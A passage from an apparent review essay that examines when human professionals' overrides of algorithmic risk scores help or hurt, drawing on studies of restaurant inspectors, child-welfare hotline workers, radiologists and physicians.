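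The inspectors most often said they overrode the list because it ignored distance. But Glaeser and colleagues found that an unvisited restaurant on the algorithms' lists was often closer than the one the inspector went to next. They also found little sign that inspectors were concentrating on more serious violations or more popular restaurants. The restaurants inspectors chose had gone somewhat longer without an inspection, at 181 days compared with 165 and 153 for the algorithms' choices, but these differences could be due to chance.

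Mistaken rules of thumb are a more likely explanation. People involved in the trial said that inspectors expected more violations at older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants. The inspectors' picks were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 3.2 and 1.7 years for the two algorithms' picks.

This is good evidence against the particular excuses the researchers tested, but the trial was small. Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, including fewer than 60 of the top-ranked ones that only one algorithm had picked. Nobody knows how clean the others were. If inspectors skipped them because they knew they were clean, the algorithms' advantage is smaller than it looks. The inspectors didn't favour the restaurants the algorithms ranked highest, but they could have used knowledge of their own. Glaeser and colleagues also interviewed 29 inspection departments, and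 one manager gave a plausible example: restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections as the season approaches, because they get busier and fall behind on hygiene.

### Telling a goal from an error

The simplest way to separate beliefs from goals is to ask for a prediction before asking for a decision. An inspector could write down how many violations she expects at each restaurant. If she expects few where the algorithm predicts many, a visit will show which prediction is right. If she also expects many but skips the restaurant anyway, she must have another reason. People may distort their predictions to justify what they want to do, so it would help to reward them for accuracy.

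Researchers can also correct the belief and see whether the decision changes. In the example of the two judges, showing both of them that 40% of such 19-year-olds commit a new felony should change the second judge's decision but not the first's. Virginia came close to this experiment when it gave judges a score that rated young people as high risk. For young people, the judges moved only about a quarter of the way towards the algorithm's recommendation. This is consistent with judges correcting some mistakes but still being lenient on purpose in a good deal of cases, though they may also have distrusted the score.

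The opposite experiment changes the consequences of a decision but not the information available, as the Kentucky law and the elections roughly did. An employer could test Weitzner's model this way by hiding the algorithm's advice from managers in randomly chosen cases and telling workers which cases those were. If workers overrode less often and more accurately in those cases, reputation would be a likely reason for some of their overrides in the other cases.

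If overrides serve another goal, the outcomes should also reflect it. If parole officers raise supervision levels to prevent violence, the people whose levels they raise should be at higher risk of violent crime than others with the same score, even if their overall rearrest rate is lower. Researchers should name the goal before they look at the results, because almost any set of overrides will do well on some outcome by chance.

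## Child welfare call workers and wrongly calculated risk scores

Human discretion should be most valuable when an algorithm breaks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers saw wrong risk scores for about 17 months because of a software fault, and they seem to have made reasonable decisions anyway. The evidence is much weaker on whether they had information that a working algorithm would have lacked.

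### How the Allegheny tool works

Since August 2016, staff at Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. The first version combined two models. One estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. Each model scored every child in the report from 1 to 20, and workers saw the highest of these scores.

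If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation. A supervisor could still decide not to investigate by documenting a reason, which is a lenient override. Other scores came without an explicit instruction, so disagreeing with them counts as an override only if we choose a threshold ourselves. State law requires the county to investigate certain serious allegations whatever the score, and the studies below exclude those cases.

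The models used county records, such as earlier child welfare reports, criminal history, mental health treatment and welfare benefits. Workers could look up the same records and also knew what the caller had said, which the models did not use. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), a caseworker usually gathered the facts, recommended whether to investigate, and only then ran the tool. A supervisor then read the report and the score and made the final decision.

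### Seventeen months of wrong scores

Soon after the launch, some database queries began wrongly returning zero, so the tool could treat a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. The county later discovered the fault and recalculated the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the corrected ones in 11,802 referrals where workers had a choice.

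Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

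Workers did take the tool into account. Their overall investigation rate stayed at about 45% after its introduction, but the rate rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose corrected score qualified for the mandatory label. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, and that full automation would have been risky.

The same researchers later reanalysed the data. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a second paper titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, give counts for 10,946 referrals, which show how widespread the errors were:

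| Displayed score | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Most of the errors were small, but the fault removed the mandatory label from 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had it and wrongly added it to 41.

### Did workers catch the errors?

If the 57% figure for mistaken labels comes from about 41 referrals, its margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points, so the difference between 57% and 66% could easily be due to chance.

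The 57% should also be compared with the figure for similar cases without a label. If workers had recognised the mistaken labels, they would have investigated both groups equally often. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that the odds of investigation were about 2.4 times as high with a mistaken label (p = 0.02, above the 0.01 threshold they had set). When workers investigated mislabelled cases, those cases were less likely to lead to services. Workers may therefore have followed some of the mistaken labels, perhaps because they needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

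The missing labels provide better evidence, because many of the other errors needed no correction. A case shown as 17 instead of 19, for example, still looked risky. Workers investigated cases that had wrongly lost the label about as often as cases that had kept it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found this even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Workers were much worse at discounting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Below the highest range of scores, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored cases with the same displayed score. The fault may explain part of this difference, because a worker who finds four earlier reports in a file has a clear reason to distrust a low score, but a file with little in it is a less obvious reason to distrust a high one.

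Workers may also have avoided some errors without recognizing them as errors. They apparently never detected the fault itself, and the tool didn't show them the inputs behind a score. If they usually made their recommendations before they ran the tool, many of their judgements could not have been influenced by a false score. Making the recommendation first is a useful safeguard even if nobody notices that a score looks wrong.

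Finally, the corrected score is what the algorithm would have predicted if it had worked properly, and that prediction could also be wrong. A worker who agrees with the corrected score may therefore still have made the wrong decision about a family.

Some recalculated scores differed from the originals because the county's information about the adults in a case had changed, for instance about who was suspected of the abuse. An investigation could produce such information, so a worker's decision to investigate might make the original score look too low. The researchers think these changes affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

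### Repairing a score or adding to it

Suppose 200 children each have a displayed score of 12. The score is correct for 100 of them, and 10 of those children are in serious danger. The other 100 should have a score of 17, but the database is missing their families' earlier reports. Of these children, 30 are in serious danger.

A worker reads the files and notices the earlier reports. She investigates 60 children from the second group and 30 from the first, but within each group she chooses no better than chance. Of the 90 children she investigates, 21 (23%) are in danger, compared with 19 (17%) of the 110 she does not investigate. Her decisions therefore contain information that the displayed score lacks.

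However, the call worker's decisions contain no information that the corrected score lacks. Among children with the same corrected score, those she investigates are in no more danger than the rest. She has restored observable information that the algorithm was supposed to use, so her judgement will no longer improve on the score once the county repairs the database. She would have added private information if she had picked out the children whose callers described something alarming, and those children had been in more danger than others with the same corrected score.

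Correcting for malfunctions and adding private information are both valuable skills, but they justify different policies. If workers mainly correct for malfunctions, the county needs people who can read the original records, and it could add automatic checks for suspicious zeros. Workers should have a say even when the software works perfectly if they add private information.

De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that workers could still see the correct records and think this probably helped. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Newer staff who have always had a score might be less practised at reading a file without one.

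One result in the reanalysis suggests that workers did more than restore missing records. Fogliato and colleagues compared cases with the same corrected score, adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the worker who handled the call. The odds of investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. Workers who only restored the missing records would have treated both kinds of case alike. The underestimated cases were also more likely to lead to services or a reopened case after an investigation, so they may have been riskier than their corrected scores implied.

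Private information from the phone call could explain this, but so could the records. The fault did not affect families at random, and families with long histories had the most records that could go missing. The score reduces hundreds of facts to 20 levels, so workers may have weighted observable information differently, giving some part of a family's history more weight than the algorithm did.

The evidence on services has two other weaknesses. Nobody knows how many of the families that workers didn't investigate would have qualified for services, which is an example of the selective labels problem. And the child welfare staff who decide whether to accept a family for services can see the same history that call workers see. If call workers and investigators both pay close attention to earlier reports, they will tend to agree even if those reports are a poor guide to danger.

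### Racial disparity and accuracy

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child in a report that scored 15 or more. They found that the policy would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in workers' decisions was 9 points. Cheng and colleagues also found that the policy would have been more accurate than the workers' decisions.

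The county then told them that it used different data and exclusion rules, and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the study with it:

| | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Black children investigated, tool alone | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| White children investigated, tool alone | 51.0% | 50.0% |
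| Black children investigated, workers with tool | 61.8% | 50.2% |
| White children investigated, workers with tool | 52.8% | 43.1% |
| Accuracy, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, workers with tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The finding about disparity survived, but the finding about accuracy reversed. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

Even with perfect data, this measure of accuracy would be a poor test of overrides. It counts an investigation as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. But the decision itself affects both outcomes. If workers don't investigate a child whom the tool would have selected for investigation, the county is less likely to remove the child, which makes the tool look wrong, and someone is more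 likely to report the child again, which makes it look right. In the new data, nearly 60% of children would be investigated under the hypothetical policy, while workers investigated fewer than half, so the comparison mixes the ability to rank cases with the choice of threshold, as in the Dane County bail trial.

The threshold doesn't explain the whole difference in disparity. Fogliato and colleagues held the investigation rate constant and found that relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations in 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of other cases. The actual figures were 62% and 53%.

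A smaller racial gap doesn't show that overrides added information, because random overrides would shrink it too. In the original data, workers departed from the hypothetical policy for about 36% of children. If they had reversed that policy's decision for a randomly chosen 36%, they would have investigated about 56% of Black children and 50% of white children. That 6-point gap is smaller than the gap in the workers' actual decisions.

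Interviews give a better idea of why workers disagreed with the tool. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021. In one case, a judge had asked the agency to look into a family that scored 20, the maximum, but the caseworker saw no point in investigating because the child was already in custody. Another caseworker wanted to investigate a low-scoring case because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, and someone had made a similar report before.

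Both caseworkers used facts that the score ignored or underweighted, but only the second doubted its estimate of danger. The first thought an investigation wouldn't help, whatever the family's risk. Staff also said they cared about immediate safety as well as long-term risk, so some overrides may have served aims that the accuracy figures don't measure.

Several workers believed the tool overestimated risk for families who relied on public services, because those families leave more records. Some also said they adjusted for racial bias in who gets reported. Adjusting in these ways could correct flaws in the data, but the interviews can't show whether it made decisions more accurate.

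Cheng and colleagues also report that supervisors overrode 21% of mandatory labels. They calculated this rate from corrected scores, so it includes children whose label was never displayed because of the fault, which left supervisors with no label to override. The rate therefore isn't comparable with the 34% implied by the displayed labels in the faulty-score study.

### A new version and a later evaluation

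The faulty-score and disparity analyses both describe the first version of the tool. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a second version replaced it in December 2018. The new version predicted a different outcome, had a new display, and used birth records but not welfare benefits. It also introduced a low-risk label, under which the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override this label too, which allows an explicit harsh override that the first version lacked. The county still uses the tool, which Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes as predicting whether a judge will order a child's removal within two years.

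*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using referrals from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate referrals involving Black children than those involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the racial gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

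This is compatible with the finding that workers reduced the tool's disparity. Workers using the tool can have a smaller racial gap than both the tool alone and workers without it. But according to the later study, overrides contributed little to the reductions in disparity. These were concentrated among high-risk referrals, where the default was to investigate, so part of the benefit probably came from supervisors accepting that default more consistently.

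Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that errors in both directions fell for Black and white children, judging by later removals. Their comparison over time can't separate the score's effect from those of the mandatory label and workers' remaining discretion. Two of the three researchers also had a stake in the result, because they belonged to the team that the county hired to develop the tool, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

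### A randomised trial with hospital outcomes

A trial of a similar tool in Colorado measured what happened to the children themselves. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, followed 4,681 children reported to one county's child protection agency between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers decided each morning which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal from home within two years.

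The score came mainly from a family's history with child protection services and did not use the current allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all of its inputs. They recorded looking at the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

Few children have a confirmed diagnosis of maltreatment, so Grimon and Mills measured harm with an index of six kinds of hospital visits, including visits for injuries, substance exposure and emergencies that better care might have prevented. Hospital records cover children whether or not the agency investigated them, so the index avoids the problem of missing outcomes in the Allegheny studies.

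| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of access to the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The results are encouraging but not conclusive. All six kinds of visit fell, but none of the declines was significant at the 5% level. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them or the analysis of the worst 1%. They detected no change in new reports to the agency or in removals from home.

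Teams with access to the score seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Access didn't change the number of investigations or lead teams to investigate more of the high-scoring children. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also suffered somewhat less harm afterwards. The teams' notes mentioned custody, siblings and changes over time more often, which suggests that having a quick summary of a family's history let them pay more attention to the current allegation.

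The trial is good evidence for giving workers a score, but much weaker evidence for letting them override one. It randomly varied whether workers saw the score, and workers had the final say in both groups. Legal constraints ruled out a third group in which the algorithm decided alone. The tool also issued no recommendation and had no mandatory label, so strictly speaking, workers had nothing to override.

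To fill that gap, Grimon and Mills simulated a policy of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that children whom workers had investigated, but who would not be investigated under this policy, would have been no worse off without an investigation, which favours the algorithm. They then varied how much they assumed an investigation would help the children who would be investigated only under the policy. Under the assumptions they consider realistic, workers with the score still did better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract's statement that workers with the score would outperform automation is therefore stronger than the result.

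The most relevant evidence on overrides comes from children who had the highest possible risk score, 20, but whom workers decided not to investigate. When workers couldn't see the score, these children later came to almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than the average child. When workers could see it, the figure was only about 0.1. We would expect this difference if workers were combining the score with useful private information from the call. But the evidence comes from a small group at one of 20 score levels, and the difference is not quite significant (p = 0.07).

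## Radiologists and other physicians: useful knowledge, poorly combined

The child welfare workers in Colorado seem to have combined a risk score fairly well with what callers told them. Professional radiologists did worse at a similar task in a large experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The radiologists had useful information that an AI system lacked, and the AI was more accurate than most of them. But seeing the AI's predictions did not make their diagnoses more accurate on average.

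### The experiment

The researchers asked 227 radiologists to diagnose past patients of Stanford University's health system from their chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologist saw the AI's predictions and whether she saw the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This produced four conditions, from the X-ray alone to the X-ray with both.

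For each patient, the radiologist used a slider to rate how likely various abnormalities were, and said whether each needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad abnormalities, airspace opacity (a cloudy patch in the lung) and an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest.

Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients each, with 15 in each condition. Another 33, all in Vietnam, read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget what they had seen. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. In the last two groups, the researchers could see how each radiologist's assessment of the same patient changed between readings.

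The AI was CheXpert, an academic model published in 2019 and trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image, so the clinical history was private information. The history was private only because hospital notes are hard to share for training, and a newer system that could read the notes would make much of it observable.

The experiment tests how well radiologists weigh an algorithm's prediction against their own evidence, a skill that good overrides depend on. It doesn't measure overrides directly, because CheXpert gave probabilities, not recommendations.

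The experiment differed from routine practice. The radiologists knew that the cases were old and that their answers would affect nobody. They had seen 50 examples of the AI's output, but had not had months to learn where it goes wrong. But they were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays, and offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

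### A reference standard from five specialists

Hospital records would not have reliably shown who was right, because many chest abnormalities have no definitive test. Where one exists, doctors tend to order it only if a radiologist has reported something suspicious, which again creates the selective labels problem.

Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each diagnosis against a reference standard, an independent judgement of the case. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York read all 324 cases, with the clinical history, and gave a probability for each abnormality. If their average probability was above 50%, the researchers counted the abnormality as present. This gave every case an answer, whatever the radiologists in the experiment decided.

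But the standard can't establish whether a patient was ill. If the five specialists gave 70%, 60%, 55%, 40% and 35%, their average is 52%, and a radiologist who says the lung is clear is marked wrong. She is also marked wrong if she correctly spots something that all five missed. The main results held when the researchers left out the ambiguous cases or lowered the cut-off to 30%. Those checks deal with the borderline cases but not with the ones all five specialists got wrong.

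The standard may also overstate the value of the clinical history. The specialists had read the same notes, so a radiologist who reads them is more likely to agree with the specialists, even where the notes are misleading.

### Clinical history helped, but AI predictions didn't

The researchers measured how well the AI and each radiologist ranked patients, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own estimate scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's prediction lacked. Among patients with similar AI predictions, those with an abnormality received higher estimates from radiologists who hadn't seen the prediction.

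Seeing the clinical history brought radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the reference standard, a small but statistically significant gain of roughly one percentage point.

Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists no significant gain, although it moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer on each patient.

The average combines gains and losses in accuracy. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, but less accurate when the probability was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own and harmed the accuracy of those who had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there.

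About 48% of radiologists did gain, but it's hard to tell in advance who will. Yu and colleagues studied 140 of the participants in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024). According to Agarwal and colleagues, that study shows neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicts who benefits. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, who found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy realistically.

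### Two errors in combining evidence

More information should never make an ideal reasoner worse on average, since she could always ignore it. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of belief updating from the economist David Grether. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1. In the model, a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction forms new odds like this:

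new odds = (own odds)^d × L^b

Here L is the strength of the AI's evidence, given what she already knows:

L = P(AI's prediction | abnormal, own reading) / P(AI's prediction | normal, own reading)

The exponents b and d are the weights she gives to the AI's evidence and to her own. An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1. If b is lower than d, she underweights the AI, which the researchers call automation neglect. They estimate b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave far too little weight to the AI.

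This can't be the whole explanation. Underweighting good advice only makes it less useful, so something else must have pushed radiologists in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist's estimate is 50% before she sees the AI's prediction and should be 5% afterward. If she moves only to 34%, she has wasted much of the advice, but her estimate is still more accurate than it was.

The second error is treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so they often react to the same shadow. A radiologist who overlooks this drops "own reading" from the formula for L and asks only how common such a prediction is among abnormal and normal patients in general. If the AI's probabilities are accurate on average, L then becomes:

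L = AI's odds / odds for the average patient

### Counting the same shadow twice

Suppose 20% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on Mrs Hill's X-ray and puts her probability of having the abnormality at 50%. The AI also predicts 50%, based only on the same shadow. Its prediction adds no new evidence, so the correct probability is still 50%.

If the radiologist treats the AI's assessment as independent of her own, she divides its odds of 1 by the average patient's odds of 0.25 and concludes that its evidence multiplies the odds by four. This raises her own odds from 1 to 4, or a probability of 80%, but it counts the shadow twice. If she also underweights the AI as much as the radiologists in the experiment did, her odds rise only by a factor of 4^0.26, or 1.43, which gives a probability of 59%.

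The table shows what happens if the AI gives other predictions for the same patient. The correct answers in the first two rows are invented, but they are plausible for two readers of the same image.

| AI's prediction | Correct probability | Radiologist counts the X-ray twice | She also underweights the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 8% | 34% |
| 40% | 43% | 73% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 59% |

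In the first row, the AI's prediction is confident, and the main problem is underweighting: the radiologist moves her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. In the second row, the AI's estimate is lower than hers, so she should lower her own. She raises it instead, because the AI's 40% is still well above the average patient's 20%. Underweighting the AI makes this error smaller, which suggests that simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more could backfire.

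The real radiologists made the mistake in the second row. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities on average with the AI than without it, while an ideal reasoner would have given lower ones.

The researchers tested the explanation further by calculating, for each reading, the update that ignores the overlap and the update that allows for it. They then sorted the readings by how the two compared:

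| Update that ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Expected effect of the AI | Actual change in distance from the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | Helps | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, but too far | 52% | Could help or harm | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 23% | Harms | +4.2 points |

The effects have the signs the theory predicts, and two rival models, in which radiologists allow for the overlap, fit the data much worse. But the chosen model gets the sizes wrong. For example, it predicts an improvement of only 1.8 points in the first row. Agarwal and colleagues also did not preregister this part of the analysis, and it assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything in the X-ray that she and the AI both reacted to.

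They did rule out one alternative explanation, that radiologists report the higher of the two probabilities because they fear being sued. That would explain why radiologists raised their estimates when the AI was uncertain, but not why they lowered them when it was confident that nothing was wrong.

The two errors suggest that a radiologist's disagreement with the AI is most useful when she forms her estimate before seeing its prediction.

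### Sending each case to the radiologist or the AI

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, a hospital might do better by not asking them to combine it. Agarwal and colleagues considered three ways of handling each case: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI. The hospital looks at the AI's prediction and picks the option with the lowest value of:

cost of a missed abnormality × expected harm from errors + cost of the radiologist's time

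Expected harm is measured in missed abnormalities. Judging by the radiologists' own choices, a false alarm is about half as bad as a miss.

The following invented numbers show why the third option rarely wins:

| Errors per 100 cases | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident that nothing is wrong | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| AI uncertain | 40 | 30 | 34 |

In the first row, the radiologist does better with the AI's help than without it, but the AI alone does better still. In the second, she does better than the AI, but only when she doesn't see its prediction.

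To analyse the experiment's results for airspace opacity, the researchers assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. If a missed abnormality costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should handle more cases, up to 51%, mostly without the AI. The best division of labour would reduce the harm from errors and save about $4.90 per patient compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case.

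These figures come directly from the experimental data, so they don't depend on the model of belief updating. But they reflect how radiologists behaved with this AI. If the radiologists had combined the evidence perfectly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with the AI, so good training could change the result.

The analysis also covers only one abnormality at a time. If a radiologist has to look at the X-ray for some other reason, letting the AI decide about airspace opacity saves little of her time. Radiologists who know they receive only the cases that are difficult for the AI may also read them differently.

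Under this arrangement there are no overrides, because each case has only one decision-maker. It resembles the simulated policy for bleeding patients, in which physicians decided only for the group where their judgement added most. Alternatively, the radiologist could record an estimate first, and a formula could combine it with the AI's. Judging by the score of 0.88, this could work well, but radiologists might start exaggerating their estimates to get the result they want. The researchers leave that question to future work.

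### Breast screening in Germany

AI seems to have worked better in breast screening, where one widely used system gives an assessment only when its confidence is high. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

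Two radiologists in the programme read each woman's mammograms independently. If either of them sees something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall her for more tests. The AI added two features for radiologists who used its software:

- **A "normal" label.** The AI put this on the examinations it considered least suspicious, about 57% of the total. Radiologists could see it before they started reading.
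- **A warning.** If a radiologist marked an examination as unsuspicious and the AI considered it highly suspicious, the software showed her where to look and asked her to reconsider. She could accept or reject the warning.

The AI gave no assessment for the remaining examinations, roughly four in ten. These are the kind of cases in which CheXpert's predictions did harm. The radiologist also saw the warning only after she had reached her own conclusion.

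When at least one of the two radiologists used the software, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Pairs using the software also recalled slightly fewer women, though that difference could be due to chance.

The study wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for examinations that the AI had already labelled normal. To correct for this, the researchers had to change their analysis plan and weight the data by the AI's label and by which radiologists had read the examination. Several checks gave similar results. The team included people from Vara, the company that makes the software.

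The randomised MASAI trial in Sweden supports the same conclusion. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, the trial assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported or standard reading. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading detected 5.0, with no significant increase in false positives. But the AI also determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination, so the gain reflects the whole system, not just how well radiologists weighed its advice.

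### When radiologists rejected the label or the warning

PRAIM is unusual because it reports what happened after radiologists disagreed with the AI in routine practice. Recalling a woman whom the AI had labelled normal is a harsh override, and rejecting a warning is a lenient one. The figures below cover the 260,739 women in the group with AI support:

| Route to recall | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
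|---|---|---|---|
| AI had labelled the examination normal | 1,905 | 20 | 1 |
| Radiologist accepted a warning | 541 | 204 | 38 |
| All other recalls | 9,157 | 1,455 | 16 |

Radiologists sent 8,032 women to a consensus conference despite the normal label. The conferences recalled 1,905 of them, 20 of whom had cancer. So the radiologists had noticed something real in a few cases, but it took about 95 recalls to find each cancer, compared with about six for other women.

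Eisemann and colleagues simulated a policy under which nobody reads the examinations labelled normal. Cancer detection would have risen by 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have fallen by 15% instead of 2.5%. Whether the overrides were worthwhile depends on how many women a screening programme is willing to recall to find one more cancer.

Not all of these were deliberate overrides. In 59% of the AI-supported examinations, only one of the two radiologists used the software, so the one who flagged the examination may never have seen the label. The label also doesn't seem to have discouraged many radiologists from flagging examinations, since about 5% of those labelled normal went to a conference in both the AI-supported and comparison groups.

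Radiologists in the AI-supported group did find fewer cancers among these examinations, at 1.3 per 10,000 compared with 2.3. This raw comparison is only weak evidence that the label made them less watchful, because there were just 45 such cancers altogether and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software.

The warnings were much more productive. The software showed 2,233, and radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some.

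Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, or 52%, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. If cancer was even a tenth as common among them as among the women whose warnings were accepted, the rejected warnings included about 22 cancers, slightly more than radiologists found by disregarding the normal label. The researchers plan to check after two to three years of follow-up, when some of the missed cancers will have caused symptoms or shown up at the next screening.

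Finding more cancer isn't always a benefit. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2. By rejecting some of the warnings, radiologists may have spared women treatment they didn't need.

### A stroke guideline that ignores bleeding

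Physicians also override much simpler algorithms. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, makes strokes about five times as likely. The drug warfarin prevents many of these strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeding. The CHADS2 score, which became a guideline in 2006, helps physicians decide whom to treat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke. Physicians knew about the score and often mentioned it in their notes, but many didn't follow it.

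Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, first concluded that most of these departures were mistakes. They used machine learning on data from eight randomised trials to estimate how the benefit of treatment varies between patients. They found that measurable differences between patients didn't justify most of the departures, and estimated that stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes.

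Their newer analysis, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025), reaches a very different conclusion. It uses data on about 112,000 patients in the US veterans' health system. The patients whom warfarin would protect most from strokes also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding, which the score ignores. If warfarin is most dangerous for the patients who are already most likely to bleed, following the score strictly could be worse than choosing patients at random.

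Suppose warfarin lowers Mr Hart's risk of a stroke by 6 percentage points and Mrs Lane's by 3, and a bleed is as bad as a stroke. If the drug raises each patient's risk of bleeding by 3 points, Hart gains 3 points overall and Lane gains nothing, so a score based on strokes ranks them correctly. But if Hart is frail and the drug raises his risk of bleeding by 5 points and Lane's by only 1, he gains 1 point and she gains 2, so the score ranks them in the wrong order.

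Abaluck and colleagues found that none of the physicians did better than the score if the harm from bleeding is unrelated to the benefit, but more than 90% did if the harm is proportional to a patient's existing risk of bleeding.

The trials can't show which assumption is right. They enrolled healthier people, with an average bleeding risk of 2.7% without treatment, compared with 5% among the veterans. Treated trial patients with a higher predicted risk of bleeding did bleed more often, which favours the physicians. But the same prediction failed among untreated patients, the group it was meant to describe, so the result for treated patients is weak evidence.

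The physicians do appear to have taken bleeding into account, so this may be another case of omitted payoffs.

The study can't show whether physicians knew anything beyond the medical record. The 90% figure describes physicians simulated with a statistical model of how real ones responded to predicted benefit and bleeding risk. Anything else that influenced a real physician, such as noticing that a patient was unsteady on his feet, counts as noise in that model.

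### Testing for heart attacks

In the emergency department, physicians' departures from predicted risk look more like errors. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) built an algorithm to predict which patients were having a heart attack, then compared its predictions with physicians' decisions about whom to test. The physicians never saw the predictions, so, as in the New York bail study, none of their decisions were overrides.

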